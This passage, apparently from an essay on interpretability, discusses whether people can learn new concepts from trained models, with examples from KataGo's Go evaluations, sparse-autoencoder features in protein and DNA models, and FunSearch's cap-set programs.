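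The most direct attempt to teach new Go knowledge came from Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*. They studied KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top players, and wanted to know which groups of stones its evaluation depends on. Their method removes stones from the board and records how the evaluation v changes. For two stones a and b, the effect that needs both of them is

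I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

If the evaluation is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only a, 0.1 with only b and 1.0 with both, the joint effect is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The same idea extends to larger groups. Ten stones have 1,024 possible groups, and in the first version of the method about 80–85% of them had a negligible effect.

Zhou and colleagues then had professional players look at groups that appeared often. Many of the network's judgements made sense to the players, such as that a certain white stone wasted a move. Others confused them, including one group of three stones that the method rated as good for White and another that it rated as good for Black. These puzzling groups might be new ideas or artefacts of the method. A board with stones missing is unlike the boards the network learned from, and Zhou and colleagues found that the network's evaluations became distorted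 when one colour had many more stones than the other. They corrected for this, but some artefacts may remain. They did not report testing whether the players learned anything.

This method needs only inputs and evaluations, so it doesn't look inside the network. Filan's observation therefore still seems to hold for Go, and Olah's hope that people could learn AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort remains untested.

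Computing cost is unlikely to explain the gaps in what researchers have read from Go programs. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's main training run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Its final network had 20 blocks with 256 channels, the same dimensions as the AlphaZero chess network. The run used about 12,000 GPU-hours, roughly three times Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for one large transcoder on Gemma 2 9B, and the chips were older and slower. Any university group could afford to train dictionaries on a network of this size. Money and computing time explain many of the gaps for language models, but for Go programs it is more likely that few researchers have tried, or that they don't know what to look for.

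Filan suggested starting with the late stages of a game, when the board breaks up into separate regions. Mathematicians have a theory for working out the value of each region and combining those values, and he knew of nobody who had checked whether the programs use it. Because the theory gives exact answers, researchers could tell whether a network had found the same method, found a different one that also works, or memorised common cases. A different working method would be a machine concept that people could check against known answers.

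### Proteins and genomes

Trained models can infer what a protein does from its sequence better than any person can. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small model, with about eight million weights, from ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They compared each feature with database annotations such as binding sites and structural motifs. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, covering up to 143 known concepts. No layer had more than 46 single neurons that matched an annotation, and these covered at most 15 concepts.

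Most features in the dictionary still had no match. An unmatched feature could be badly learned, could represent a known concept that the database lacks, or could represent something biologists haven't noticed. Simon and Zou had a language model describe some of these features, which helps with the second case but much less with the third. They also showed that features can reveal missing entries in the database. Such a finding comes from the model's internals, but it is a new fact about one protein, expressed with a concept biologists already had.

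Similar evidence comes from Evo 2, a much larger model trained on DNA, released in 2025 with up to 40 billion weights. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on a smaller version and reported features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. Nobody had taught the model these categories, so the features are evidence that it shares some concepts with biologists, much as AlphaZero does with chess players.

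Biologists can test an unmatched feature without describing it in words. They could change the part of a protein that the feature marks and measure in the laboratory whether the protein still works. If it stopped working whenever the feature disappeared, and no known motif explained this, the feature would be tracking something real. To learn the concept, biologists would still have to work out what the marked regions have in common, and they could check their answer only by using it to predict the feature in new proteins.

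### New mathematics

When an AI system produces new mathematics, people can learn a great deal from its outputs alone. In FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2023, a language model wrote many short programs, an automatic checker scored them, and the best ones were given back to the model to build on. The programs were meant to build the largest possible cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

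The researchers could read the winning programs. In one, on a related construction, they noticed a symmetry among groups of coordinates that they had not known about. They used it to narrow the search and got a better result. They could learn this mathematical idea from the system's output, without examining any activations, because the system had to write its answer as a short program.

A written proof is also an output, and if it uses a new idea, mathematicians can study the idea on the page. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, which helps people trust the proof but does little to help them understand it. Mathematicians may reconstruct the idea themselves, or they may learn only that the proof is correct.

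The internals of a theorem-proving model might contain what a proof leaves out, such as why the model tried one approach and abandoned another. So far, the clearest mathematical method researchers have read from a network's weights is the clock method for modular addition, which they found in a network far too small to prove theorems. Doing the same for a model that proves new theorems would be much harder, because researchers could not recognise the method from a textbook.

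Researchers could adapt the grandmaster study to test whether they had succeeded. They would find a feature that is active just before the model makes a decisive step, give mathematicians a set of problems in which it is active, and see whether they then solve new problems faster. A second group would study the model's best proofs for the same length of time. If both groups improved equally, studying the proofs would have been enough without finding the feature.
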